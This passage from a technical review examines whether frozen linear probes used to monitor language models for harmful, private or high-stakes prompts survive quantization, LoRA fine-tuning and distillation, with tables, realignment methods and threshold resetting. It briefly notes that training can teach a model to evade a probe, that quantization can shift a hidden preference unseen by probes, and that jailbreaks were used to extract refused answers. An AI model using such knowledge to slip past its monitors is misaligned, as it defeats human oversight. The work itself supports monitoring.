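At 6 bits, perplexity in the long windows improved although only about half of the features survived, so an engineer who checked only that number would have missed the damage. With short blocks, perplexity got worse at 6 bits. At 7 bits, it improved on both tests while almost a fifth of the features degraded. Duan suggests that mild rounding may happen to help the model on this text, but did not establish why.

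The survival figures also depend on Duan's choice of cutoff. On Pythia at 6 bits, 62% of features survived at a cutoff of 0.9, but 80% would have survived at 0.8 and 44% at 0.95. Duan also used a crude quantization method that rounds each weight to the nearest step, with a single step size for a whole row of weights. At 4 bits, this method raised perplexity by 46%, while Chen and colleagues' 4-bit format raised the prediction error of a much larger model by the equivalent of a 2% to 4% rise in perplexity. The last row of the table is therefore a poor guide to the 4-bit models that companies serve.

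Strong features survived far more often than weak ones. When Duan ranked Gemma's features by their highest value in the original model, 92% of the top quarter survived at 6 bits, compared with 5% of the bottom quarter. Deleting small weights, another way to compress a model, harmed mostly the same features.

*Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (Singh and Sajjad, 2025) reported more reassuring results, finding no drastic internal change between 16-bit models, mostly of 3 to 7 billion parameters, and their 8-bit and 4-bit copies. The share of "dead" neurons, whose values stay near zero on every input, barely changed. In the first layer of one model, it was 23.35% at 16 bits and 23.43% at 4 bits. The match between the models' confidence and their accuracy also changed little in most cases. Exceptions included a 4-bit Llama-2-7B, which lost 14 points of accuracy at recognizing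 toxic comments, and an 8-bit Phi-2, which lost 17 points on film reviews.

The two studies measured different things, so they don't really conflict. Singh and Sajjad mostly compared totals, such as the number of dead neurons. That number can stay the same after quantization even if the value of every live neuron changes, and a probe depends on those values. Duan's token-by-token comparison is more relevant to probes, although it covers smaller models.

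### How a probe can survive when features do not

Neither study tested a frozen probe, so the following is inferred from their results. If quantization adds an error e to an activation, the probe's score changes by w·e, so only the part of the error along w matters. With the typical cosine of 1/64 from the previous section, a random error of 20% of the activation's length would change the score by about 0.3% of that length. This is negligible if harmful and harmless prompts are 10% of an activation's length apart, but it could obscure a feature whose whole signal is 0.3% of that length. That would fit Duan's finding that weak features degrade most.

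A probe can also combine many weak signals. Suppose a test set is half harmful and half harmless, ten features each have the value 2 on the harmful prompts and 0 on the harmless ones, and quantization adds independent noise of typical size 0.7 to each feature. The noise would lower each feature's correlation with its old values to roughly 0.8, so Duan would class each one as degraded. A probe that adds up the ten features separates the two kinds of prompt by 20 instead of 2, but the noise grows only to 0.7 × √10, or about 2.2, because independent errors partly cancel. The sum would have a correlation of about 0.98 with its old values.

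Some evidence supports this picture. *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared the 50 main directions of variation in a model's activations before and after quantization. At 4 bits the two sets remained more than 80% similar, even on factual questions that the quantized model had started to get wrong. The error resembled random noise. Direct tests are rare, but *NeuroFilter* (2026) reports that its probes for detecting attempts to extract private information were largely robust to the level of quantization.

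The argument fails if the errors aren't independent. Zhou and colleagues found that at 2 bits the similarity of the main directions dropped to nearly zero and the error lay mostly along the directions the model uses for its signal. A linear probe is unlikely to work on a 2-bit model of this kind, but the model itself is useless anyway.

Methods that quantize activations as well as weights can also produce errors that don't average out. *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (Sathyanarayanan and Xu, 2026) studied models that round activations to 4 bits. A few very large values make the steps between rounded values wide, and everything smaller than half a step becomes zero. This coordinated loss of signal hurt the models' ability to retrieve information from the prompt far more than random noise of the same size did. Rotating the activations first, as *QuaRot*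 does, makes the error behave much more like noise. Even then, perplexity rose by 6% to 16% while accuracy on factual questions fell by 10% to 23%, and the models mostly lost rare facts. A probe for a rarely used concept may be at similar risk, though nobody has tested this.

### A preserved signal with different behaviour

Quantization may change a model's behaviour even if it leaves the activations along a probe's direction almost unchanged. Masud and Shefa (2026), in *Audit at the Precision You Deploy*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on number sequences written by a copy of the model told to love pandas. The sequences never mentioned pandas, but the fine-tuned model named the panda as its favourite animal about 55% of the time, compared with 17% for a control. One 4-bit quantization method raised the figure to about 64%, and another lowered it to about 29%, although their rounding errors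 were almost the same size.

The experimenters also located the direction that fine-tuning had added to the activations. Under the method that strengthened the preference, this direction kept a cosine of roughly 0.9 with the original. Adding random noise of the same size to the weights preserved the direction about as well but lowered the panda figure by 1 to 22 points. A probe on that direction would have given similar readings in both cases.

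This result comes from one harmless preference in one model, and the preference may have been unusually fragile. When Masud and Shefa taught the same preference with text that openly praised pandas, neither 4-bit method changed it much. They could not tell whether this was because the training text was open or because the training had changed the weights less. In the fragile case, though, a probe could have transferred well to the 4-bit model and an auditor could still have learned little from it about how often that model would say "panda".

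## Experiments with fine-tuned versions of the probed model

Fine-tuning is meant to change a model's behaviour, whereas quantization is meant to preserve it. Nothing in ordinary fine-tuning keeps the model's activations close to those the probe was trained on.

In an early experiment, *SaLoRA* (2025), which describes a way to fine-tune models without weakening their safety training, trained linear probes to separate safe from harmful exchanges using the attention outputs of Llama-2-chat-7B. The probes' accuracy fell by more than 10% at every layer on copies of the model fine-tuned with LoRA adapters. Because accuracy depends on a threshold, the probes may have ranked the examples badly, or all the scores may only have shifted.

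### Duan's benchmark of twelve updates

A much larger test appears in a second paper by Duan, *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026). Duan used two chat models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and trained probes for four monitoring tasks:

- Harmfulness: telling harmful prompts from harmless ones in WildGuardMix, a public safety dataset.
- Personal information: telling texts that contain concrete personal details from texts that don't.
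- Refusal-compliance: telling unsafe requests from safe ones that merely resemble them, using the 450 prompts of a public test set called XSTest.
- High stakes: telling high-stakes situations from low-stakes ones on the same topics, using artificial templates.

All four monitors classify the prompt. Despite its name, the refusal-compliance monitor predicts whether a request is unsafe, not whether the model refuses it.

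The probes were logistic regressions on the residual stream at the last token of the prompt. For each task and model, Duan trained five probes at each of six layers (4, 8, 12, 16, 20 and 24), using a different random 85% of the training data for each of the five. Duan then froze the probes and ran the test prompts through updated versions of the models.

Five of the twelve updates were quantization methods. Two came from the bitsandbytes library, one using 8 bits and the other using the 4-bit NF4 format. The other three were GPTQ and AWQ, which round only the weights, and SmoothQuant, which rounds both weights and activations to 8 bits.

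The other seven updates were fine-tunes. Duan trained three LoRA adapters, one for following general instructions, one for safety and refusals, and one for rewriting text without personal information. Three more updates were the same adapters after merging, which adds the product BA permanently to the weight matrix W instead of computing it separately for each request. The last was a safety adapter made with QLoRA, which trains an adapter on top of a base model stored in 4 bits.

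Two models, four monitors, twelve updates, six layers and five probes give 2,880 combinations, which Duan calls cells. Three methods had no public quantized copy of Gemma, which left 2,520 cells. Before the full run, Duan set two criteria for failure. A cell has a "big drop" if the probe's AUC falls by 0.05 or more, and an "operational failure" if its AUC after the update is below 0.70. All the probes met the eligibility requirement of an original AUC of at least 0.75.

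| Update | Cells | Median change in AUC | Big drops | Operational failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bitsandbytes, 8 and 4 bits | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| GPTQ and AWQ | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| SmoothQuant | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Across all five quantization methods, 1.9% of cells had a big drop. The studies of individual features in quantized models did not test frozen probes directly, as this experiment does, and the result supports the idea that a probe can keep working when many weak features don't. Duan attributes this to quantization methods aiming to preserve the model's outputs. That can't be the full reason, because a frozen probe fails on a rotated model even though the model's outputs are exactly the same. The closeness of the rounded weights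 to the original ones probably matters more. None of the five methods rotates the residual stream, so the 1.9% figure doesn't apply to methods that do, such as *QuaRot*.

Almost half of the LoRA cells had a big drop. For any cutoff between 0.03 and 0.07, the rate of big drops stayed below 7% for quantization and above 35% for every kind of fine-tuning. Fine-tuning harmed probes at most depths, so a developer can't avoid the problem by reading an earlier layer.

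Merging the adapter into the weights, rather than keeping it separate, made almost no difference. Only three pairs of cells showed a big drop in one version but not the other. The damage therefore comes from the change in the weights, not from how the server applies it.

The thousands of cells represent far fewer experiments. The 720 LoRA cells come from six adapters, three for each model, and the 240 QLoRA cells come from two. Duan retrained the safety adapter with three random seeds, and the median change in AUC varied by at most 0.024. This suggests that randomness in training has little effect on the result, but two models and three kinds of training data are a small sample of what companies do to their models.

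The table's comparison between LoRA and QLoRA is also less clear because the only QLoRA adapter was a safety adapter, while the LoRA rows average over three kinds of training. Safety training seems to degrade some probes more than other training does. In a later part of the study, the harmfulness probe deteriorated mainly after safety fine-tuning and lost only 0.017 of AUC after privacy fine-tuning. Some of the gap between 43% and 54% may therefore come from the training data, not from the 4-bit base model.

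### Which monitors fail

The four monitors differed widely. The last two columns give the median change in recall, in percentage points, at false-positive rates of 1% and 5%.

| Monitor | Median AUC before | Median change in AUC | Big drops | Operational failures | Recall at 1% | Recall at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.848 | −0.089 | 57.1% | 28.4% | −6.7 | −13.8 |
| Harmfulness | 0.946 | −0.024 | 35.9% | 4.3% | −10.0 | −8.7 |
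| High stakes | 0.983 | −0.014 | 21.0% | 4.0% | −11.7 | −6.9 |
| Refusal-compliance | 0.993 | −0.005 | 7.9% | 0% | −3.3 | −1.7 |

These rates understate the effect of fine-tuning, because a third of each monitor's cells are quantized models, which produced only 16 big drops in total. Among the fine-tuned models alone, the personal-information probes had a big drop in 82% to 86% of cells, and the refusal-compliance probes had one in at most 12%.

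Duan offers two possible reasons why the personal-information probe is so fragile. The first is that it detects a narrow detail of the text, which the model may represent along directions where activations vary little, and fine-tuning may displace such directions more easily than those for a broad concept like harmfulness. The second is that two of the seven fine-tunes directly retrained how the model handles personal information. This second reason can't explain everything, since the probe lost between 0.13 and 0.15 of AUC under all three updates in Duan's later repair test, which included safety fine-tuning. The probe was also the weakest to begin with, so a loss of about 0.15 was enough to count as an operational failure, compared with 0.29 for the refusal-compliance probe.

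The high-stakes probes typically lost only 0.014 of AUC, but their recall, the share of high-stakes prompts they caught, fell by almost 12 percentage points at a 1% false-positive rate. AUC averages over every threshold, whereas recall at 1% depends on the few negative examples with the highest scores. Duan's test sets had about 150 negative examples at most, so a 1% rate allows a single false alarm and one odd prompt can change the result. The 5% figures are steadier. Both recall figures assume that someone chooses a new threshold after the update to bring the false-positive rate back to 1% or 5%, so a monitor with a frozen threshold could do worse.

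Probes that read the model's answer may be even more fragile than probes that read the prompt. In a small check of 12 cells, the answer probes lost 0.082 AUC and the prompt probes lost 0.030. Many deception probes read answers, so this difference deserves a larger test.

### Refusal fine-tuning of two Qwen models

Bakker and Louizos repeated part of Duan's experiment with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They trained linear probes on 315 XSTest prompts, tested them on the other 135, and read the same six layers as Duan. They updated the models by fine-tuning on 256 or 512 examples from BeaverTails, another safety dataset. Half of the examples kept their original safe answers, and the other half paired an unsafe request with a short refusal. The update was very small, with only 32 or 64 adjustments of the adapter's weights.

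The table gives the average change in AUC, on a scale of 100 points, for standard probes:

| Update | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit quantization | −2.3 | −0.3 |
| 4-bit quantization (NF4) | −3.6 | −0.2 |
| LoRA, 256 examples | −9.7 | −8.1 |
| LoRA, 512 examples | −8.0 | −5.1 |
| QLoRA, 256 examples | −9.3 | −4.8 |
| QLoRA, 512 examples | −9.8 | −5.8 |

Refusal fine-tuning reduced probe performance far more than quantization did on both models. On the smaller model, most of the loss from quantization came from one of the six layers. Bakker and Louizos's own anchored probes, which describe activations by their angles to fixed examples, generally lost less when they combined all six layers.

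Here LoRA and QLoRA used the same training data, and QLoRA was not consistently worse. On the 7-billion-parameter model with 256 examples, its effect was clearly milder than LoRA's. This strengthens the suspicion that Duan's higher rate for QLoRA is partly due to the safety data.

The losses on XSTest are surprisingly large, since Duan's most stable monitor used the same prompts. However, the fine-tuning data differed, and Duan's median included quantized models. The amount of training doesn't seem to explain the size of the loss either, because doubling the number of examples reduced the loss with LoRA and slightly increased it with QLoRA.

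### The signal usually moves instead of disappearing

A frozen probe could fail because fine-tuning erased the distinction it relied on or because fine-tuning moved that distinction to another direction. To find out which, Duan trained new probes on the fine-tuned models in 42 cells. The new probes recovered a median of 98.1% of the lost AUC, so the information was still there and a linear probe could still detect it. For example, if a probe's AUC had fallen from 0.95 to 0.85, a typical new probe would have reached about 0.948.

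Fine-tuned models can also share part of the direction. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) reports that probes for harmful behaviour trained on one fine-tuned model scored above chance on another in all 30 pairings. Scoring above chance is a weak criterion, since an AUC of 0.55 would meet it, but meeting it in every pairing would be unlikely if each fine-tune had moved the signal in an unrelated direction.

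*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) shows that training can also teach a model to evade a frozen probe, so the figures for ordinary updates do not cover deliberate concealment.

### Label-free realignment

If the signal has only moved, a developer may be able to convert the new activations back into the old coordinates and keep using the old probe. Duan fits a matrix A for this purpose and writes the repaired probe as

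h(Aφ(x)),

where φ(x) is the updated model's activation on prompt x and h here stands for the frozen probe. The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect a set of prompts. They need no labels.
2. Run each prompt through the original model and the updated one, and store both activations.
3. Choose A so that multiplying it by each new activation gives a vector as close as possible to the old activation on the same prompt.
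4. For every later prompt, multiply the updated model's activation by A and score the result with the old probe.

In the earlier quarter-turn example, A would be a quarter turn in the opposite direction. It would turn (−1, 2) back into (2, 1) and bring the score from −1 back to 2.

Realigning a linear probe amounts to replacing its weights w with Aᵀw, where Aᵀ is the transpose of A, because the score w·Aφ(x) + b equals (Aᵀw)·φ(x) + b. The developer doesn't need to label any data to do this. The same A works for every linear probe at that layer, but each update and each layer needs its own matrix.

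Fitting the map A requires pairs of old and new activations from the same prompts, because the overall distribution doesn't determine the map. A spherical distribution, for example, looks the same after any rotation, so comparing the old and new distributions wouldn't reveal which rotation had occurred. The pairs do, because they show where each prompt's activation moved. Duan tested this by shuffling the pairs, so that A was fitted to match each new activation to the old activation of a different prompt. The probes then did much worse than with no repair. A random rotation also failed to repair them.

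A developer therefore has to keep the original model, or at least a set of prompts with their original activations. With 4,096 coordinates, A has almost 17 million entries, and plain least squares needs at least 4,096 prompts to determine them uniquely. Restricting A to rotations, or penalizing large entries, reduces the number of prompts needed. An outside auditor who has the old activations but only the new model's outputs can't fit A.

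Duan tested realignment in 216 cells. Of these, 105 needed no repair, and realignment repaired the other 111. A repair counted as successful if it recovered at least half of the lost AUC or brought the AUC above 0.70. The second condition is lenient, since a harmfulness probe that had fallen from 0.95 to 0.85 would meet it without repair. The AUC values after the best realignment are more convincing, because they are close to those on the original model. The personal-information probes reached 0.853 to 0.861, compared with 0.855 originally, and the harmfulness probes reached 0.954 to 0.958, compared with 0.951. Duan had also prepared more demanding repairs, including retraining with a few labels, but no cell needed them.

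Duan's method may not work for other kinds of probe. Duan's monitors classify prompts, and a harmful prompt remains harmful whichever model processes it. But with a deception probe, the original model may answer a question honestly while the fine-tuned model lies. Fitting A on that question would pull the fine-tuned model's activation towards the original model's activation for an honest answer, which could hide the change that the probe should detect. Duan did not test this case.

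### Why a repaired AUC is not enough

Duan measured how well the probes ranked examples, but not how many false alarms they would raise at a frozen threshold. Shire and Kim (2026) measured these false alarms in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*. They fine-tuned the base model Mistral-7B with LoRA on three datasets: Alpaca, which teaches general instruction following, and two safety datasets, HH-harmless and PKU-SafeRLHF. They trained each adapter for 25, 100 or 400 steps. They set the probe's threshold to target 1% false positives on the original model.

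The nine fine-tunes changed AUC little, with a median change of about −0.009, and none met Duan's criteria for failure at the layer selected for the probe. The false-positive rate sometimes rose sharply, however. After 25 steps on PKU-SafeRLHF, it was 21 times the target at the worst layer, so a probe there would have flagged about a fifth of harmless prompts. After the same number of steps on Alpaca, it was at most 1.6 times the target. HH-harmless raised the rate even more than PKU-SafeRLHF, but its conversations contained some of the test prompts, so the PKU-SafeRLHF result is more reliable. Across the layers of all nine fine-tunes, a check built from Duan's criteria caught only 4.3% of the cases in which the false-positive rate had at least doubled or halved.

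This is the uniform shift of scores described earlier. Shire and Kim measured how far the average harmless activation moved, in units of each coordinate's normal spread, and how closely the movement lined up with the probe's direction. The movement was nearly perpendicular to the probe in every case, but small differences in angle mattered because the movement was long:

- PKU-SafeRLHF, 25 steps: length 51.2 and cosine 0.041, so a movement of about 2.1 along the probe's direction.
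- Alpaca, 25 steps: length 28.9 and cosine −0.001, so a movement of about −0.04.

Shire and Kim suggest that safety training moves the activations of harmless prompts towards the side the probe classifies as harmful. This is plausible because such training makes the model treat more requests as potentially harmful, but the measurements don't establish the cause.

As in Bakker and Louizos's experiment, more training did not mean more damage to the probes. The false-positive error, averaged over layers, was largest after 25 steps for all three datasets. A company therefore can't assume that its probes will stay accurate after a brief fine-tune.

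Realignment did not reliably fix the threshold. Since Duan does not specify how to fit A, Shire and Kim tried both ridge regression, which allows any linear map but penalizes large entries, and the Procrustes method, which allows only rotations and reflections. After realignment, the false-positive rate was off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all nine fine-tunes with ridge regression and in three with Procrustes. AUC remained good in every case, but it had also been good before realignment.

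Choosing a new threshold worked better. Shire and Kim tested this on released updates, most of which turned a base model into a chat model. Before they reset the threshold, the false-positive rate had risen from 1.01% to 15.12% in the worst case, while AUC had fallen by only 0.006. When they scored 1,000 stored harmless prompts on the updated model and reset the threshold, the average false-positive rate returned to within 2% of its target. A developer who realigns a probe should therefore also measure its false-positive rate and reset the threshold if necessary.

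It is still unclear why AUC fell so much less in this study than in the other two. Shire and Kim say they can't isolate the cause because the models, data, tasks and amounts of training all differ. The probes also differ. Shire and Kim averaged activations over all the tokens of a prompt, and chose the layer and the penalty on large probe weights by testing them on the original model. Duan, like Bakker and Louizos, read only the last token, at six fixed layers. The penalty seems to matter, because on the released updates the largest fall in AUC at any layer was 0.106 with Shire and Kim's selected penalty and 0.157 with the software's default, which Bakker and Louizos used. A carefully tuned probe may lose less AUC when the model is fine-tuned.

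### Predicting which probes will fail

Retesting every probe after every update takes time, so Duan also tried to predict the change in AUC in advance, using a statistical model such as a random forest. The model's inputs include the type and purpose of the update, the monitor, the layer, the probe's original accuracy, and measures of how far apart the two classes lie on the original model. None of these inputs requires running the updated model.

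A table of past averages is already a good guide, since anyone can see that fine-tuning harms personal-information probes. Duan therefore compared the predictor with the best of eight such tables. Each test withheld one group of results and measured how well the predicted order of damage matched the real one, where a score of 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation:

| What the predictor had not seen | Best table | Predictor |
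|---|---|---|
| One update | 0.632 | 0.724 |
| One family of updates | 0.581 | 0.717 |
| One monitor | 0.617 | 0.669 |
| One model | 0.643 | 0.669 |

Duan had required an improvement of at least 0.05, and the predictor achieved it in every test except the one with an unseen model. The study included only two models, so the predictor had to be trained on one and tested on the other, and how well it would work on a new model is largely unknown.

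The predictor is useful for deciding what to check first. When only 30% of the cells could be retested, following its ranking found up to 38 percentage points more of the big drops than simpler rankings did. But it can't certify that a probe still works. Its typical error was about 0.024 of AUC, while the median loss under LoRA was 0.037, so it can easily misjudge whether a probe's loss exceeds the 0.05 threshold. It also predicts only AUC, which can stay almost the same while false alarms multiply, as Shire and Kim's fine-tunes show. Duan recommends retesting monitors after any fine-tuning and spot-checking them quickly after quantization.

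## Experiments with distilled and instruction-tuned successors

Tsatsos tested probes that detect harmful requests and found that they lost almost no accuracy when moved from a base model to its instruction-tuned and distilled successors. A base model has only learned to continue text. Instruction tuning trains it to follow requests and hold a conversation, and distillation can make it a reasoning model. These are much larger changes than the small LoRA adapters that damaged many probes.

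### Four base models and eight successors

The base models were Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B. Each has a chat version from its own developer and a distilled version from DeepSeek. DeepSeek fine-tuned the distilled versions on 800,000 examples curated with its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, while Bakker and Louizos used at most 512 examples for their refusal fine-tunes.

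Tsatsos trained the probes on XSTest, a set of safe and unsafe prompts that use the same alarming words. For example, the safe prompt "How can I kill a Python process?" has the unsafe counterpart "How can I kill a person?" XSTest has ten types of safe prompt, such as figurative language and historical events, and eight types of unsafe prompt, with 25 prompts of each type. Tsatsos combined each safe type with its unsafe counterpart, which gave eight groups. He trained each probe on seven groups and tested it on the eighth, so the training data excluded the prompts most similar to the test prompts.

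The probe was a logistic regression on the average activation over a prompt's last eight tokens. Tsatsos chose the layer using only the seven training groups, then applied the probe to both successors with the same weights, layer and rescaling.

The table shows AUC on XSTest. "Rotation" is the angle between the original model's safety direction and its successor's. The safety direction runs from the average activation on safe prompts to the average activation on unsafe ones.

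| Base model | Successor | Rotation | Base probe on base model | Base probe on successor | New probe on successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Distilled | 34.9° | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Chat | 33.6° | 0.878 | 0.872 | 0.899 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Distilled | 35.1° | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Chat | 24.2° | 0.908 | 0.925 | 0.948 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Distilled | 31.2° | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 |
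| Qwen2.5-14B | Chat | 17.4° | 0.899 | 0.926 | 0.951 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Distilled | 30.5° | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Chat | 17.1° | 0.931 | 0.938 | 0.948 |

The move to a successor changed the AUC by between −0.011 and +0.027. Tsatsos also tested prompts from OR-Bench, a benchmark the probes had not been trained on. It has 1,319 prompts that sound harmful but were classified as safe by its moderation system, and 655 that were classified as toxic. On these prompts, the AUC changed by between −0.015 and +0.053.

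These results don't rule out a modest loss. For the distilled Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the 95% interval extends down to −0.045, close to what Duan calls a big drop. Tsatsos warns that the intervals are too narrow, because the eight tests share most of their training data. A small average change can also hide a failure on one kind of prompt. When Tsatsos used a single fixed layer for the distilled Llama model, the AUC fell by 0.125 on prompts about historical events, although such figures are noisy because each group contains only 50 to 75 prompts.

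Even when an old probe's AUC stays stable on the successor, a developer can get a higher AUC by training a new probe on that model. The new probe beat the old one in all eight cases, by 0.006 to 0.033, because the successors separate safe from unsafe prompts better than their base models do. Results on OR-Bench were mixed. Retraining raised the AUC from 0.755 to 0.815 on the Qwen2.5-14B chat model, but lowered it from 0.763 to 0.735 on the Qwen2.5-Math-7B chat model.

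In a preliminary run, Tsatsos also tried successors trained only by reinforcement learning. Their activations were almost identical to the base models', with cosines of at least 0.9998, and the AUC changed by at most 0.002. This is weak evidence about reinforcement learning in general, since these models had barely changed, and the coding experiment described earlier shows that reinforcement learning can make a probe stale.

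### Why a large rotation cost so little

Distillation rotated the safety direction by about 30 to 35 degrees. To find out whether that was unusual, Tsatsos built 38 other directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt is longer than the median. Most of them rotated about as far, so distillation seems to have changed the model's representations in general, not just the safety direction.

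The cosine formula predicts that a probe keeps 0.82 to 0.86 of the class separation after such rotations. Tsatsos found that the old probe achieved 0.88 to 0.98 of the separation that a new probe achieved on the same distilled model.

Tsatsos's explanation is the one given earlier, that movement at right angles to a probe's weights does not change its reading. It needs one more step, because a new probe could use a difference that the old one does not detect. Suppose the two classes lie 2 apart along the old probe's direction, with a spread of 1. Distillation preserves this difference but adds another of 1.15 at a right angle, which turns the safety direction by 30 degrees. If the spread in the new direction is also 1, a new probe can combine both differences for a separation of 2.31, so the old probe keeps 87% of it, as the formula predicts. But if prompts vary widely in the new direction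 for unrelated reasons, with a spread of 3, the added difference helps so little that a new probe reaches only 2.04, and the old one keeps 98% of that.

The evidence for this pattern is thin. Only one of the four distilled models clearly exceeded the prediction on its own, and among the chat models two were above it and two below. The results show more clearly that the angle was a poor guide to accuracy. The four distilled models had rotations of more than 30 degrees and AUC changes of −0.011 to +0.010, so an auditor would have been wrong to discard the probes because of the angle.

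### Transfer of a probe that reads wording

A filter that searches prompts for alarming phrases works equally well on every model because it uses only the text. A probe that detects the same phrases should also transfer well, since every successor receives the same text and has to represent it somehow. Good transfer would then be weak evidence that the successor kept the base model's concept of harm.

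To measure how much can be predicted from the text alone, Tsatsos trained classifiers on only the prompts. The best one, which counted sequences of three to five characters, had an AUC of 0.728 on XSTest. The base models' probes reached 0.878 to 0.931 and beat it in every group. If only the information available to the text classifier had transferred, the probes' AUC on the successors should have fallen towards 0.73. It stayed at 0.872 or above, so at least on XSTest, more than simple wording transferred.

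The probes' advantage over the text classifier was smaller on OR-Bench, where the classifier reached an AUC of 0.640 and the probes 0.669 to 0.840. The Llama probe beat the classifier by 0.03, yet its AUC rose by 0.042 on the distilled model. A probe can therefore transfer well while improving little on a classifier that counts characters. Cheng Wang and colleagues, in a 2026 study that Tsatsos cites, found that simple word counts detected malicious prompts as well as probes did, and that both methods failed on new kinds of data.

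### What happened at a fixed threshold

Most of Tsatsos's results are AUCs, but the study also includes two fixed thresholds. One is the default for logistic regression, a score of 0, at which the probe considers "safe" and "unsafe" equally likely. On the base models, the probes flagged these shares of prompts:

- Toxic prompts: 59% to 81%.
- Harmless prompts that sound harmful: 29% to 42%.
- Ordinary instructions, such as a request for tips on staying healthy: 0% to 3%.

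The probes therefore respond partly to whether a request sounds harmful. They flagged even more of the harmless prompts on the distilled models, 38% to 68% of them. Because the AUC barely changed, they probably flagged more toxic prompts too, though Tsatsos gives no figure. In the worst case, a company that kept the old threshold could have blocked about two thirds of these harmless requests.

For the other threshold, Tsatsos used the score that catches 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts. On the same base models, this threshold caught only 19% to 34% of OR-Bench's toxic prompts, so it failed to transfer to new prompts even when the model didn't change. Some of the drop may be due to overfitting, since the probes had trained on all of XSTest and a classifier with thousands of weights tends to give its own training examples extreme scores.

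### Why three studies of the same prompts disagree

Duan and Bakker and Louizos also used XSTest in the experiments with fine-tuned models described in the previous section. Their results differ considerably from each other and from Tsatsos's.

| | Tsatsos | Duan | Bakker and Louizos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in AUC | −0.011 to +0.027 | −0.005 | −0.048 to −0.098 |
| How they summarized it | Mean for each successor | Median over all updates | Mean for each type of fine-tune |
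| Model the probe was trained on | Base | Chat | Chat |
| Update | Distillation or instruction tuning | Quantization, or adapters for instructions, safety and privacy | Adapters trained partly on refusals |
| Tokens | Average of the last eight | Last token | Last token |
| Layers | Best layer on the training groups | Six fixed layers | Six fixed layers |

Layer choice can't be the main reason the results differ, even though Tsatsos picked a good layer and the others did not. Tsatsos also tested a simpler probe, the difference between the class averages, at every layer, and the largest loss was 0.030. Duan and Bakker and Louizos read the same six layers and still disagree.

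The choice of tokens may matter more. At the last token of a prompt, the model is about to begin its answer, and refusal training changes what it does at that point. An average over eight tokens depends more on the words of the request. Shire and Kim averaged over the whole prompt and also found little loss of AUC after safety fine-tuning. However, Duan read only the last token and found the XSTest probes stable. The probes' median change was between −0.001 and −0.010 in the three updates of the repair test, which included safety training.

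Duan wrapped the prompts in the chat format that a deployed model normally receives, whereas Tsatsos gave plain text even to the chat models. Tsatsos's results are therefore only indirect evidence about a chat model in normal use.

Differences in the training data could explain some of the disagreement. Bakker and Louizos paired every unsafe request in their fine-tuning data with one of five short refusals. This repetition may push the activations of unsafe prompts strongly in one direction. DeepSeek's 800,000 examples were probably far more varied. The amount of training can't explain the disagreement, since the probes still worked after the far larger update. Nobody has tested whether the repetition matters.

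Much of the gap between Duan's results and those of Bakker and Louizos could come from how the studies summarize them. Suppose fine-tuning changes the AUC at six layers by 0, 0, −0.01, −0.01, −0.02 and −0.25. The probes look stable by the median change (−0.01) but stale by the mean (−0.048). This is a realistic possibility because Duan's large drops were concentrated in particular layers and tasks. Duan's median also includes the quantized models.

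Tsatsos also had a more favourable starting point. Base models separate safe from unsafe prompts less well than their successors do, so the successors' improvement can offset what the probe loses. Duan's XSTest probes started at 0.993, so they had almost no room to improve. But even compared with new probes on the successors, Tsatsos's old probes were at most 0.033 worse on XSTest. That is still less than the smallest loss Bakker and Louizos found from fine-tuning.

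The token position and the refusal data together seem the most likely reason Tsatsos and Bakker and Louizos disagree. Running an eight-token probe and a last-token probe on the same refusal-trained model would show how much the position contributes.

### Earlier evidence from models with a shared base

Before Tsatsos's study, researchers had reused other tools within a model family. In *SAEs (Usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on base models and applied them to the chat versions. They replaced the chat model's activations at one layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. On a scale where 100% means no loss, the base autoencoder for Mistral-7B scored 98.85%, and one trained on the chat model scored 99.01%.

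These figures exclude the less than 1% of activations with unusually large norms, mostly at the first token of a text, which the base autoencoder reconstructed very badly. Training it on another 5 million tokens fixed this, while training a new autoencoder needed 800 million. On the first version of Gemma 2B, transfer failed altogether. That chat model's weights differ unusually far from its base model's, which the experimenters think explains the failure.

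Transfer worked better on the next generation of Gemma. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) reports that an autoencoder trained on the base model increased prediction error by 0.863 on Gemma-2-2b and by 0.886 on its chat version. Both increases are large, and the autoencoder did nearly as much damage to the base model as to the chat version. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) also describes this kind of transfer, with an autoencoder trained on GPT-4o's base model and applied to chat conversations on later versions.

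An autoencoder can reconstruct activations well even if some of its features have changed meaning. Tsatsos summarizes a later comparison of Gemma-2, Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 models in which base autoencoders reconstructed chat activations only 7% to 8% worse, but the features activated in different patterns. A probe that relies on a few of those features could therefore fail.

Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025), in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, transferred linear probes from base models to chat models. The probes predicted numbers, such as the average IQ a model would give for a country. Chat models usually refuse such questions, so the researchers obtained answers with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals. They trained each probe on the base model's activations and answers, applied it to the chat model's activations, and compared its predictions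 with the jailbroken answers.

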